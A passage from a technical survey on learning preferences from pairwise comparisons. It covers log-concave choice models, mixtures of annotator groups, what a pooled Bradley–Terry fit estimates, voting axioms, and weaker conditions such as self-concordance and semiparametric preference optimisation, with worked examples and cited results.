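The method assumes that a model with the true preferences would give flipped labels almost no probability. This assumption is unrealistic for close calls. If A leads B by 0.5, the logistic model predicts that a careful person will pick B 38% of the time, and those answers are not slips.

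The researchers applied the method to Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without adding any flips, and it estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the suspect labels improved results for every training method they tried, and DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. When they read the removed examples, they found many harmful requests that a model should refuse but that both answers gave information on anyway. The labels ranked these answers inconsistently. Some of those labels may be slips, but others may come from people who disagree about which of two bad answers is worse.

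## What goes wrong when people want different things?

If the suspect labels are a minority's honest views and not slips, no single set of values can represent both sides.

### Averaging over people

Averaging log-concave choice curves over different groups can produce a curve that is not log-concave. Suppose A's lead over B is t + 6 for half the population and t − 6 for the other half, with the logistic link for both. If the average curve F were log-concave, the slope of log F, which is f/F, would never rise as t increases. Instead, it rises from 0.005 at t = 0 to 0.167 at t = 6. Around t = 0, F is almost flat at 0.5 because the first half nearly always picks A and the second nearly always picks B. F climbs again only as t approaches 6 and the second half starts to pick A more often.

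Milder disagreement preserves log-concavity. The average of two logistic curves centred at −1.9 and 1.9 is still log-concave, but with centres at −2 and 2 it isn't. In the second case, the two halves of the population pick A 88% and 12% of the time when t = 0.

In a mixed logit, normally distributed tastes with a known covariance also keep the likelihood log-concave, but tastes that fall into separate clusters can give it several peaks. Suppose half the population values option X at θ + 6 and the other half at θ − 6, with θ unknown. One person picks X over an option worth 0, and another picks an option worth 6 over X. The likelihood of these two answers has equal peaks of 0.47 near θ = −2.6 and θ = 8.6, and drops to 0.27 at θ = 3. At the lower peak, almost anyone would give the second answer, but the first is likely only from the half that likes X more. At the upper peak, almost anyone would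 give the first answer, and the second is likely only from the half that likes X less. At θ = 3, each answer is likely from only one half of the population, so each has a probability of about a half, and the likelihood is their product.

A model that must also learn each group's preferences has extra peaks for a simpler reason, which is that swapping the groups' labels doesn't change the likelihood. Suppose 100 people compare A with B twice, and 41 pick A both times, 41 pick B both times and 18 pick each once. Two equal groups that pick A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 fit this record exactly. Their leads are 2.20 and −2.20, and the log-likelihood is −104.0 whichever group comes first. Midway between these two peaks, where both leads are zero, it is −126.2. The two peaks are harmless because an optimiser finds the same population at either one. When peaks describe different populations, like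 those at −2.6 and 8.6, it may stop at the wrong one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) leaves mixtures out of its survey of estimation theory because their objective isn't concave and the methods for fitting them are mostly empirical.

### What pairwise answers reveal about hidden groups

Even an optimiser that always found the highest peak of the likelihood could not distinguish between populations that give the same answers. For example, each of the three populations below picks A half the time.

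| Population | Picks A | Same person gives the same answer twice | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody cares, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices between two options reveal only the share in the first column. Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. If two different people disagree with probability D₁ and one person disagrees with their own earlier answer with probability D₂, then D₁ − D₂ is half the variance of people's average answers, with A scored as 1 and B as −1. In the example with 100 people, D₁ is 0.50 and D₂ is 0.18, so the variance is 0.64, which matches the variance for two equal groups with average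 answers of 0.8 and −0.8. Adding a "no preference" button measures the last column directly.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their preferences. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it, noise in that answer looks like a firm preference. The general guarantee also requires about 9,000 pairs of repeated answers to classify one question correctly with 95% confidence, at the separations Saravanan and colleagues used in their simulations. The simulations themselves needed far fewer.

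Comparing more items doesn't always help. Suppose half the population gives each item i the value λ_i and the other half gives it −λ_i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every pair splits evenly whatever the λs are, so two camps with opposite values look the same as a population of indifferent people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for estimators that minimise an average loss over the answers. Without information about the annotators, none of them can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary from person to person.

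Rankings can reveal the two camps. If A, B and C are worth 2, 0 and −2 to half the people and −2, 0 and 2 to the other half, the Plackett–Luce model puts B in the middle of 77% of rankings, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent between the three. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a ranking helps because it ties several comparisons to one person. A dataset that records who gave each pairwise answer can provide the same link.

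Opposite camps of exactly equal size are a special case, and most populations are easier to identify. For two groups and n items, a Bradley–Terry mixture has 2(n − 1) unknown values and one unknown group size, and the data give one share for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four items give only six shares for seven unknowns, which is too few, while five give ten shares for nine unknowns. Zhang and colleagues prove that with five or more items, the mixture is generically identifiable from pairs alone, meaning the exceptions form a set of measure zero. Four items are enough if people choose from three options at a time or rank all the items.

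For mixtures of k Plackett–Luce models and full rankings of m items, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that some populations are indistinguishable whenever k is at least (m + 1)/2. With six or more items, however, the mixture is generically identifiable for any k up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, meaning that the exceptions are a negligible share of possible mixtures. With ten items, for example, exceptions exist from six groups on but remain negligible up to 24 groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the negative result to incomplete rankings. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern when features describe the options, where exceptions exist for any number of groups above one but two groups are generically identifiable.

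Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise answers cannot identify annotator types and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. This is compatible with the result for five items, which assumes exactly two groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A learner that relies on this assumption will treat any departure from Bradley–Terry as evidence of a second group, even if lapses caused it.

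### What a pooled fit estimates

Analysts commonly ignore the groups and fit one model to everyone's answers. One project asked workers on Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney, fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers, and used the ranking to help an algorithm set priorities for kidney exchange. The estimate is unique under the usual conditions on the win graph, but it doesn't describe any one person's values.

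When a Bradley–Terry model is fitted by maximum likelihood, it predicts exactly as many wins for each option as that option had in the data. If people compare every pair equally often, an option with a higher fitted value must therefore have more wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this to prove that the fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The theorem assumes that the model can fit a separate value for each option. The result explains Xing's example of uneven attention, where B came first because it had the highest average win rate, although A beat it head to head.

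Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The majority prefers A to both B and C, but B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%. The pooled fit ranks B first, with scores of 0.30 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. There is a case for choosing B, since everybody ranks it first or second. But the rule also rewards dishonesty, because the majority could put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B.

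Borda counts also don't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions and asks them whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, it gets a low score in the fit, even if it decides whether the other 20% can afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when each person always picks the option they prefer, no method can guarantee recovering the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. The Borda order does match the order of average utilities if the hidden differences between people are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option. The Pell Grant example violates that condition because opinions vary much more about the grant than about most advice.

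A mixed logit can measure how strongly people hold their preferences only by using the noise in each person's answers as the unit of value, so someone who answers more consistently counts as caring more. This is reasonable only if everyone answers equally carefully.

### Which voting principles survive

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) tests whether pooled maximum likelihood satisfies principles from voting theory. Its results cover a broad class of random utility models, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's.

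The fit respects consensus in the sense that it satisfies a Pareto condition. If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other option, the fit never ranks A below B. If B had the higher value, swapping the two values would make the answers more probable, so B's value cannot be higher in the best fit. This proof requires the link to be strictly increasing, but the link does not have to be log-concave.

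Log-concavity matters for monotonicity, which means that one more answer in favour of A over B never lowers A or raises B relative to any other option. Suppose there are three options and A's value is fixed at 0. The new answer lowers B. If log F is concave, the best value for C moves in the same direction as B's, so C also falls relative to A. Where log F is convex, C can move the other way. Under heavy-tailed noise, for example, B's pull on C may weaken as B drops, and an answer in favour of A could then backfire by raising C relative to A.

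The fitted ranking can still contradict majority preferences. In a counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats B in three of five comparisons, A beats C in three of five, and B beats C in ten of eleven, so the majority order is A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry fit instead puts B first, with scores of 0.32 for B, 0 for A and −1.26 for C, and a normal link also puts B first. Taken alone, B's record against C implies that B leads C by 2.30, while A's record against C implies that A leads C by only 0.41. Putting B above A fits these two records better, though it fits the five comparisons between A and B slightly worse.

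In random draws of win shares for three options, all with majorities that formed a consistent order, Bradley–Terry contradicted a majority in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone's model did so in 17.8%.

Merging datasets can also reverse a ranking they agree on. Suppose that in one dataset A beats C six times to four and C beats B 100 times to one. In another, A again beats C six times to four, but B beats A 100 times to one. A model fitted to either dataset alone ranks A above C, but one fitted to the combined data ranks C above A. The reversal seems sensible here, because the combined data contain overwhelming evidence for C over B and B over A.

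### Shared features can override a consensus

Reward models compute values from shared features, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can break even Pareto efficiency. The paper assumes that each person's ranking comes from a linear reward over known features, and that the learner must also output a linear reward. Under these assumptions, any convex loss violates both Pareto efficiency and majority consistency on some data if some reward difference gives a lower loss than a tie does, and the loss either is strictly convex or never decreases as the model's error grows. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

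A simplified version of their construction shows why. Three answers have these features:

| Answer | Detail | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

For 70% of people, detail has weight 1 and friendliness has weight 4, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 30% want less detail and don't care about friendliness, so they rank the answers C, B, A. A fourth answer, C′, has 0.02 less detail than C and 0.01 more friendliness. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the first group because it is friendlier and the second because it is less detailed.

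If people compare A with B, A with C, B with C and C with C′ equally often, the pooled Bradley–Terry weights are 0.52 for detail and 0.09 for friendliness. The fit therefore ranks C above C′, even though everyone prefers C′. Because C and C′ are so alike, the unanimous answers barely influence the weights, and the mistake does people very little harm. The general proof also relies on nearly identical options. The theorem shows that a convex loss cannot guarantee a ranking that matches unanimous preferences, but it doesn't show how often a reward model contradicts a unanimous preference that matters.

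Ge and colleagues also remark that the majority violations found by Noothigattu and colleagues depend on comparing some pairs more often than others. In the 60–40 example above, a violation occurs even though all pairs are compared equally often. Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that satisfies both principles within the space of linear rewards, but it replaces likelihood altogether.

### Modelling the disagreement

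One remedy is to learn a distribution of values for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which labellers had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no indication of which were which. They then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A model that learned distributions did so on 32% if it scored answers by the mean of their distributions, but on only 13% if it used the first percentile. The improvement therefore came from scoring divisive answers cautiously. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

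This approach assumes that the values of two responses are independent draws, even though a labeller who judges for harmlessness applies that standard to both. The version with normal distributions also divides the difference in means by an unknown spread, so its likelihood isn't log-concave.

Another approach assumes that annotators fall into a small number of types, each with its own choice model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that uses expectation–maximisation, alternating between inferring annotators' types and training a policy for each type. The mixture's likelihood can have several peaks, so the result can depend on the starting point. Chidambaram and colleagues also argue for richer feedback than a choice between two responses, because such choices can make it impossible to tell the types apart.

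Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, drop the likelihood and aim for proportional representation. They want a policy to produce each response about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data don't determine the share of people who rank a response first, but they do set an upper limit on it. If 40% of people prefer B to A, at most 40% can rank B first. The limit for each response is its lowest win rate against any other response. The method gives each response a probability proportional to its limit.

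In the 60–40 example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which are the true shares. The method does less well if half the people rank the options A, B, C and half C, B, A. All three limits are then 0.5, so B gets a third of the probability although it is nobody's first choice.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Ordinary RLHF always picked the same film, which beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time. The proportional policy won only 60% of the time, but it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because they prove that no method can both guarantee proportionality and always choose an option that beats every other by majority vote.

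The method replaces the log-concave likelihood with the assumption that everyone has a strict ranking and reports it without noise, so it treats mistaken answers as real preferences. If one in ten answers in the 60–40 example were a coin flip, C's limit would rise from 0 to 0.05, and the policy would produce C about 5% of the time.

When a dataset records who gave each answer, fitting separate values for each person preserves log-concavity, but most people give too few answers for this to work well alone. A normal prior that pulls each person's values towards a common average shares information between people. The posterior remains log-concave jointly in everyone's values and the average, as long as the analyst fixes the prior's spread. The analyst must still decide how to combine the results. A food-rescue organisation that fitted Thurstone's model to each stakeholder separately chose the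 Borda count for this step, the same rule that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit applies implicitly.

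## What other conditions could do the same work?

Lapses, heavy-tailed noise and divided populations can each make a likelihood fail to be log-concave. How much that matters depends on why the analyst needed log-concavity. Some weaker conditions still rule out false peaks or limit the error. Others don't require a known link function, but they let the analyst recover less than the full reward, sometimes only the order of the options.

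### Curvature near the truth

The error bounds use curvature only between the truth and the estimate. Restricted strong convexity, a standard condition in statistics, requires no more than that. If ℓ is the average log-likelihood per answer and g its gradient at the true parameter θ\*, the condition is

ℓ(θ\* + Δ) ≤ ℓ(θ\*) + g · Δ − (c/2) · ‖Δ‖²

for every error Δ in a restricted set. The set might contain only small errors, or only errors in directions that the data cover.

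The model with one random answer in ten meets this condition, although it isn't strongly log-concave for leads between −3 and 3. If the true lead is 1, the expected log-likelihood has a curvature of at least 0.036 for leads between −1.5 and 2, so the bound of 2/c holds for a peak in that range. The analyst can't be sure that a search will end at that peak, because a record with several different questions can have other peaks further out. An ordinary logistic fit, which has no false peaks, can supply a starting point close to the truth.

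Restricting the directions is often unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues' bound for fixed features limits the error only in the reward differences that the data contain. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, note that it also bounds the error in the weights themselves if the data vary enough in every direction. Without such a condition, no method can recover the weights efficiently, even from people who never make mistakes. For example, if all weights are positive and one option in each pair is better on every feature, people give the same answers whatever the weights are. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner that chooses its own questions can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

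### Self-concordance

For the logistic link, the third derivative of log F is never larger in absolute value than the curvature. This property, a form of self-concordance, means the curvature shrinks by at most a factor of e for each unit the lead moves. The curvature at one point therefore gives a lower bound on the curvature everywhere else, so the analyst doesn't have to limit the values in advance.

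Let c be the curvature at the estimate and r the distance from there to the truth. At a distance u from the estimate the curvature is at least c·e^−u. Integrating twice shows that the average log-likelihood falls by at least c(e^−r + r − 1) on the way to the truth. With unlimited data, that fall is at most D, the divergence between the person and the model at the true parameter, so

e^−r + r − 1 ≤ D/c.

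In the example where one answer in ten is random and the learner ignores the lapses, D is 0.0013 and c is 0.207. These values limit the error to at most 0.116, and the actual error is 0.115. The earlier bound was 0.24 when the permitted leads ran from −3 to 3, and 7.7 when they ran from −10 to 10.

The bound is still weak for strong preferences, where c is tiny. The normal link isn't self-concordant in this way because its curvature shrinks faster and faster as the lead grows.

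### A single peak without concavity

If a record contains only one pair of options, any rising link gives a likelihood with a single peak, where the predicted share matches the observed one. But a single peak doesn't limit the size of the error, because the curve may be almost flat around it. The likelihood can also lose its single peak when the record includes other pairs, as it did in the example of four contradictory answers.

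The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is more useful. It requires that

½ · ‖slope of ℓ‖² ≥ μ · (ℓ_max − ℓ)

for some μ above zero, so the slope can vanish only at the top. If the condition holds everywhere, the squared distance from the truth to the nearest best estimate is at most 2/μ times the divergence, which has the same form as the bound of two over c. Unlike strong log-concavity, the condition allows many equally good estimates, as neural networks do. In the small network whose reward difference is uv, it holds wherever the lead is bounded and u² + v² stays above some positive number. It fails at (0, 0). Since the condition can hold for each answer and fail for their sum, an analyst has to check it on the whole dataset.

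For negative ρ, ρ-concavity is weaker than log-concavity but stronger than having a single peak. A positive function f is ρ-concave for such a ρ if f^ρ is convex. Log-concavity is the limit as ρ approaches zero, and having a single peak is the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity. The Cauchy density, proportional to 1/(1 + t²), is ρ-concave with ρ = −1/2 because √(1 + t²) is convex.

In the counterpart of Prékopa's theorem for this condition, integrating out n variables turns ρ into ρ/(1 + nρ), as long as ρ is above −1/n. Cauchy noise on the difference between two options therefore gives choice probabilities with ρ = −1. The probability of a full ranking also has ρ = −1 if the options' noise follows a joint Cauchy distribution, in which extreme draws tend to affect all the options at once. The theorem doesn't apply to independent Cauchy noise, because its joint density has two peaks along some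 lines.

The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff applied ρ-concavity to markets in 1991. They needed it for only one function at a time, the demand for a single firm's product, and ρ = −1 was enough to give the firm's profit a single peak. A preference learner multiplies the likelihoods of many answers, and a product of ρ-concave functions need not be ρ-concave, so ρ-concavity can't replace log-concavity for a whole record of answers.

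### A link that only rises

All of these conditions assume that the learner knows the link. If the learner knows only that people pick A more often as A's lead grows, comparisons with equal shares must still have equal leads. For example, if people pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the two leads are the same and A leads C by twice as much, whatever the link is. With enough options, the learner can use such equal steps to measure leads, and only the unit is arbitrary.

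Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses this to train language models. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose KL divergence from a reference policy stays within a fixed cap. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy that is, so the missing unit isn't needed. (It would be needed if the developer instead set a fixed penalty on the divergence, as in DPO.) As before, let h be a policy's log-odds for one answer over another, minus the reference policy's. If the best policy is among the candidates, people pick the first answer with probability Ψ(h), where h is calculated from that policy and Ψ is an unknown increasing function. Kallus proposes three ways to find the policy without specifying Ψ.

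The first method fits the best rising curve for each candidate policy. It sorts the comparisons by h and averages neighbouring labels wherever they break the rising order, so labels of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. It then picks the policy whose curve gives the labels the highest likelihood. The method converges to the right policy, but Kallus does not prove a convergence rate, and the loss is rough and hard to optimise.

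The second method estimates the curve by smoothing, so the predicted share at each value of h is a weighted average of the labels at nearby values. It then adjusts the policy to raise the likelihood computed from this curve. Errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the result, so a fairly rough estimate is enough. Because the smoothed curve may fall as well as rise, h and −h fit equally well, and the method finishes by choosing the sign that correlates positively with people's choices.

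The third method uses pairs of comparisons. If the first answer won in one comparison and lost in another, h should be higher where it won. The method chooses the policy that gets the largest share of these orderings right. A practical version replaces DPO's loss, −log F(h) for each comparison, with −log F(h + h′) for each pair of comparisons, where h and h′ are signed so that positive values favour the winning answers. The theory covers the exact ordering objective but not this substitute.

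When the candidate policies form a simple enough class, the second and third methods recover the rewards, up to scale, with an error that shrinks like √(log n/n), almost as fast as with a known link. Richer classes can be much slower to learn. In one case Kallus works out, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with the second method and about 4,000 times as much with the third.

These guarantees still depend on curvature. Kallus proves that the second method's ideal objective falls at least in proportion to the squared distance from the truth, once the candidate is rescaled to fit as well as possible. But the proof assumes that leads stay within a fixed range and that the link's slope stays above some positive number within that range. The link must also be the same for every pair of answers. The objectives aren't concave in the policy's weights, so the theorems describe an ideal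 optimiser.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, the true link was an equal mix of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s. A population split into two camps produces a curve of this shape, and with the steepness used here it stops being log-concave at about s = 0.5. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s rose to 1.5, the second method stayed the best throughout, while DPO deteriorated. The substitute for the third method also deteriorated, because its loss is still logistic. In a small test on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, where a reward model simulated the human answers, that substitute was the most stable of the three new methods.

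### Using only the sign

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) assumes even less about the link and also works for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. It never estimates a reward. In each round, the learner adds a small random change v to the policy's weights and runs the old and new policies several times each. People see a batch of runs from each policy and say which batch is better. The learner takes a majority vote over N such comparisons, then moves the weights in the direction of v if the new policy won and in the opposite direction if it lost.

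This works because a small change in the direction v improves the policy roughly when v has a positive inner product with the gradient of the policy's average reward. Each step therefore tends to increase the average reward, although the learner doesn't know how steeply it rises.

Batches matter because a majority can favour the worse policy when people compare single runs. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 10 in 40% of runs and nothing in the rest. The second earns 4 on average, but it loses 60% of single comparisons if people reliably notice a difference of 1. Over large batches, the averages would be close to 1 and 4, so the second policy would win. However, Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average of a large batch.

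Their bound on the remaining gradient depends on the link only through its slope at zero, which is 1/4 for Bradley–Terry, so the flat tails that made rewards hard to estimate don't affect it. The result is weaker, though, because the learner approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best policy. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is of little use for a large language model. Halving the part of the error that comes from the batches requires batches 16 times as large.

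The researchers tested the method on two simulated robots, with one pair of runs per update. The table shows the average final reward for preferences simulated with either a logistic or a linear link. The comparison method, from the researchers' earlier work, always assumes a logistic link.

| Robot | Method | Logistic link | Linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Assumes a logistic link | 1,734 | 1,346 |
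| HalfCheetah | Uses only the sign | 1,589 | 1,542 |
| Hopper | Assumes a logistic link | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | Uses only the sign | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Both links have log-concave noise, so the losses in the first and third rows come from assuming the wrong log-concave link.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

A model with a rising link still assumes that each option has a single value. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) drops that assumption too, and requires only that the options have an order in which a higher option beats every opponent at least as often as a lower one does. This extends strong stochastic transitivity from three options to any number.

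Their example with four cars shows how much more the condition allows. People pick car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8. Under any rising link, car 1's lead over car 2 must be larger than car 3's lead over car 4. Adding car 2's lead over car 3 to both sides shows that car 1 leads car 3 by more than car 2 leads car 4. But people pick car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 over car 4 every time, so no single value per car can explain their choices. Two criteria can explain them if buyers always take a car that is far more economical and otherwise compare comfort.

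The condition also has some empirical support. Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study that rejected every parametric link it tested but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held. The language models that Chawla and colleagues tested, however, did not fully satisfy it.

Estimating choice probabilities without assuming that each item has a numerical value takes surprisingly little extra data. Suppose people compare every pair of n items once. If the items have values and the link is known and strongly log-concave, maximum likelihood estimates all the choice probabilities with an average squared error proportional to 1/n. If the analyst assumes only strong stochastic transitivity, the best achievable worst-case error lies between constant multiples of 1/n and (log n)²/n.

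The estimator that achieves this rate needs much more computation. It finds the closest table of probabilities that fits some order, and there are n! orders to consider. Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can compute it. A fast alternative uses singular value decomposition to split the table of results into simple patterns and discards the weak ones, which gives an error proportional to 1/√n. Even with 10,000 items, the two guarantees are close. Ignoring constants, (log n)²/n is 0.0085 and 1/√n is 0.01.

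If no pair is close to an even split, a two-stage method achieves the better rate in polynomial time. It finds the order that contradicts the fewest answers, then fits probabilities consistent with that order. But the first stage was too slow to include in the researchers' simulations. Under weaker forms of transitivity, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumptions at all.

### The median condition

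In 1975 the economist Charles Manski proposed a condition that also allows the noise to differ from one question to the next. The noise must have a median of zero for every question, so people pick the better option at least half the time. Nothing else about the noise has to be known or constant. The maximum score estimator finds the values that agree with as many answers as possible. Every answer that disagrees counts equally, no matter how much better those values rate the rejected option.

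This estimator handles Xing's example of uneven attention, where the better option wins a majority in every pair. If all three comparisons are equally common, the order A, B, C agrees with 55.7% of answers and the order B, A, C with 54.1%. The estimator therefore correctly puts A first, unlike the Bradley–Terry fit. Lapses in which people answer at random don't cause an error either, because they don't change which option has the majority. The condition fails when the majorities form a cycle.

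The estimator uses only the sign of each lead, so it converges slowly. Kallus reports that when the lead is a linear function of known features, the error in the weights' direction shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Replacing the right-or-wrong count with a smooth curve brings the rate closer to the usual one. The sigmoid loss for wrong labels is such a curve, with a fixed width. For more flexible reward functions, the signs generally don't determine the rewards, even up to scale. The objective is also hard to optimize because it is a step function. If every item has its own value, optimizing it means finding the order that contradicts the fewest answers, which is NP-hard in the worst case.

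Near-ties cause the most difficulty. Ge and colleagues prove that, with any noise whose distribution is continuous at zero, there are datasets from which a learner can't efficiently predict which option is better. In their construction, every question is about a single pair whose values are almost equal. Prediction becomes efficient when the features are well spread and few comparisons are close to coin flips. Their measure of error counts a mistake about a near-tie as heavily as any other mistake.

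### Scores that need no values

Another approach defines the target by what people choose, without assuming that hidden values explain their choices. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards of language models. An analyst picks a formula that turns choice probabilities into scores. One option is the average win rate, or Borda score. A second converts each probability to log-odds and finds the scores whose differences best match those log-odds. These are the Bradley–Terry values if the Bradley–Terry model is right. A third, rank centrality, scores each language model by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend on it if they kept switching between models according to people's preferences.

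These scores exist even when preferences form cycles, but they can produce different rankings. Suppose A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, and B beats C with probability 10/11.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Closest Bradley–Terry values | 0.27 | 0.63 | −0.90 |
| Rank centrality | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Only rank centrality puts the majority's favourite first. More data can't settle which score is right, because each answers a different question.

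To estimate a score, Frauen and colleagues split the data into parts. For each part, they train a machine-learning model on the other parts to predict the answer from the prompt and the pair of language models. They put the predictions into the formula and average over prompts. Errors in the predictions would bias the result, so they add a correction based on the difference between each actual answer and its prediction. The correction gets more weight if people rarely compared that pair, or if the score is sensitive to that prediction. They calculate confidence intervals from the spread of the corrected terms.

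In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 85% to 97% of runs with the correction, and in 5% to 20% without it. An estimator based on the Bradley–Terry model was the most accurate when that model was exactly right, but the more general estimator was more accurate when the model was wrong.

Strong preferences remain a problem for the score based on log-odds. Its sensitivity to a choice probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), the inverse of the logistic curvature, so the correction for an answer counts about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The average win rate is equally sensitive at every p. Any of these scores becomes unstable if people rarely compare some pairs. The method also assumes that, for a given prompt, the choice of which pairs to compare doesn't depend on what people would have answered.

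### Log-concave noise of unknown shape

Alovisetti and colleagues keep log-concavity, but the exact noise distribution is unknown to the learner. The noise is independent across items and has the same distribution for each, with mean zero and variance at most V. In every round, a person either ranks all k items or names only the best one. The learner must return a ranking that is ε-accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, meaning that any two items in the wrong order differ in value by less than ε.

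For full rankings, the method depends on how clearly a difference in value shows up in people's choices. If item i is better than item j by at least ε, the probability that a person ranks i above j is at least ½ + η/2, where

η = min( 2/3, ε/√(6V) ).

To prove this, Alovisetti and colleagues consider the difference between the two items' noise terms, which is symmetric and log-concave, with a variance of at most 2V. An inequality like the one Gauss proved for single-peaked distributions then limits the probability that the noise reverses the true order. With V = 1 and ε = 0.5, η is 0.204, so people rank the better item higher at least 60.2% of the time. With normal noise of that variance, the actual figure is 63.8%.

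For each pair of items, the algorithm counts how often each one ranks above the other. It stops once the margin of error is below η/4 for every pair, then draws an arrow from i to j if i ranked higher in more than ½ + η/4 of the rounds. It outputs any ranking that agrees with all the arrows. If every estimate is within its margin of error, every arrow points the right way, because the true share of rounds in which i ranks above j must exceed one half. Every pair that differs by at least ε also gets an arrow, because the better item's true share is at least ½ + η/2.

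The number of rankings required grows as V/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. With ten items, V = 1, ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the stopping rule takes about 7,500 full rankings if two items are nearly tied. V and ε matter only through the ratio ε/√V, so the analyst is in effect choosing a tolerance relative to the noise. Setting V four times too high quadruples the number of rankings needed, while the guarantee no longer holds if V is set too low.

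Alovisetti and colleagues leave open whether a milder condition than log-concavity would be enough. For full rankings, it is enough that the noise density has a single peak and finite variance. Gauss's inequality needs only a single peak, and the difference between two independent draws from any single-peaked distribution has a single peak at zero. If f is a smooth density that peaks at zero, the density of the difference falls at a rate of at least ½(f(t) − f(−t))² at any distance t above zero, so it never rises. The algorithm therefore also works with heavy-tailed noise that meets this condition. It can also allow for lapses. If one ranking in ten is random, every share moves a tenth of the way towards one half, so the learner can lower η by a tenth and collect about 23% more data.

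Log-concavity matters more when people name only the best item, because the learner then ranks the items by how often each wins, and two weak items may both win very rarely. Alovisetti and colleagues use log-concavity to prove that if i is better than j by t, then i wins at least 2/(1 + e^(−t/√(3V))) times as often as j. With power-law tails, no such guarantee is possible. Two items that trail the leader by 100 and 101 would win almost equally often.

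The winner-only algorithm stops when each item's margin of error is a small enough fraction of its winning share. The number of rounds it needs grows as V/(P_min ε²), where P_min is the winning probability of the weakest item. Here too, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Under Plackett–Luce, an item that trails the best by 10 wins less than once in 22,000 rounds, so the number of rounds needed again grows exponentially with the range of values. Full rankings avoid this growth because even the weakest items appear in every answer.

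Earlier work by Saha and Gopalan reported a much lower sample complexity for winner-only answers, but it measured mistakes by differences in Plackett–Luce strength. Weak items all have strengths near zero, so ordering them wrongly adds little error under that measure.

Both algorithms assume a fixed set of items that people see in full every time. Neither therefore fits the usual data for language models, in which people see two answers to each of many different prompts.

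### The conditions compared

In the table, "scale" means the learner recovers the sizes of differences in value, in units of the noise. "Direction" means it recovers them up to an unknown common factor.

| Condition | What it assumes about people | What the learner recovers | Cost in data and computation | Failures it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature near the truth | Choices close to a known model | Scale | Usual data; needs a good starting point if there are other peaks | Lapses at a known rate |
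| Self-concordance | Nearly logistic choices | Scale | Usual data; easy to compute | Small model errors, with no preset limit on values |
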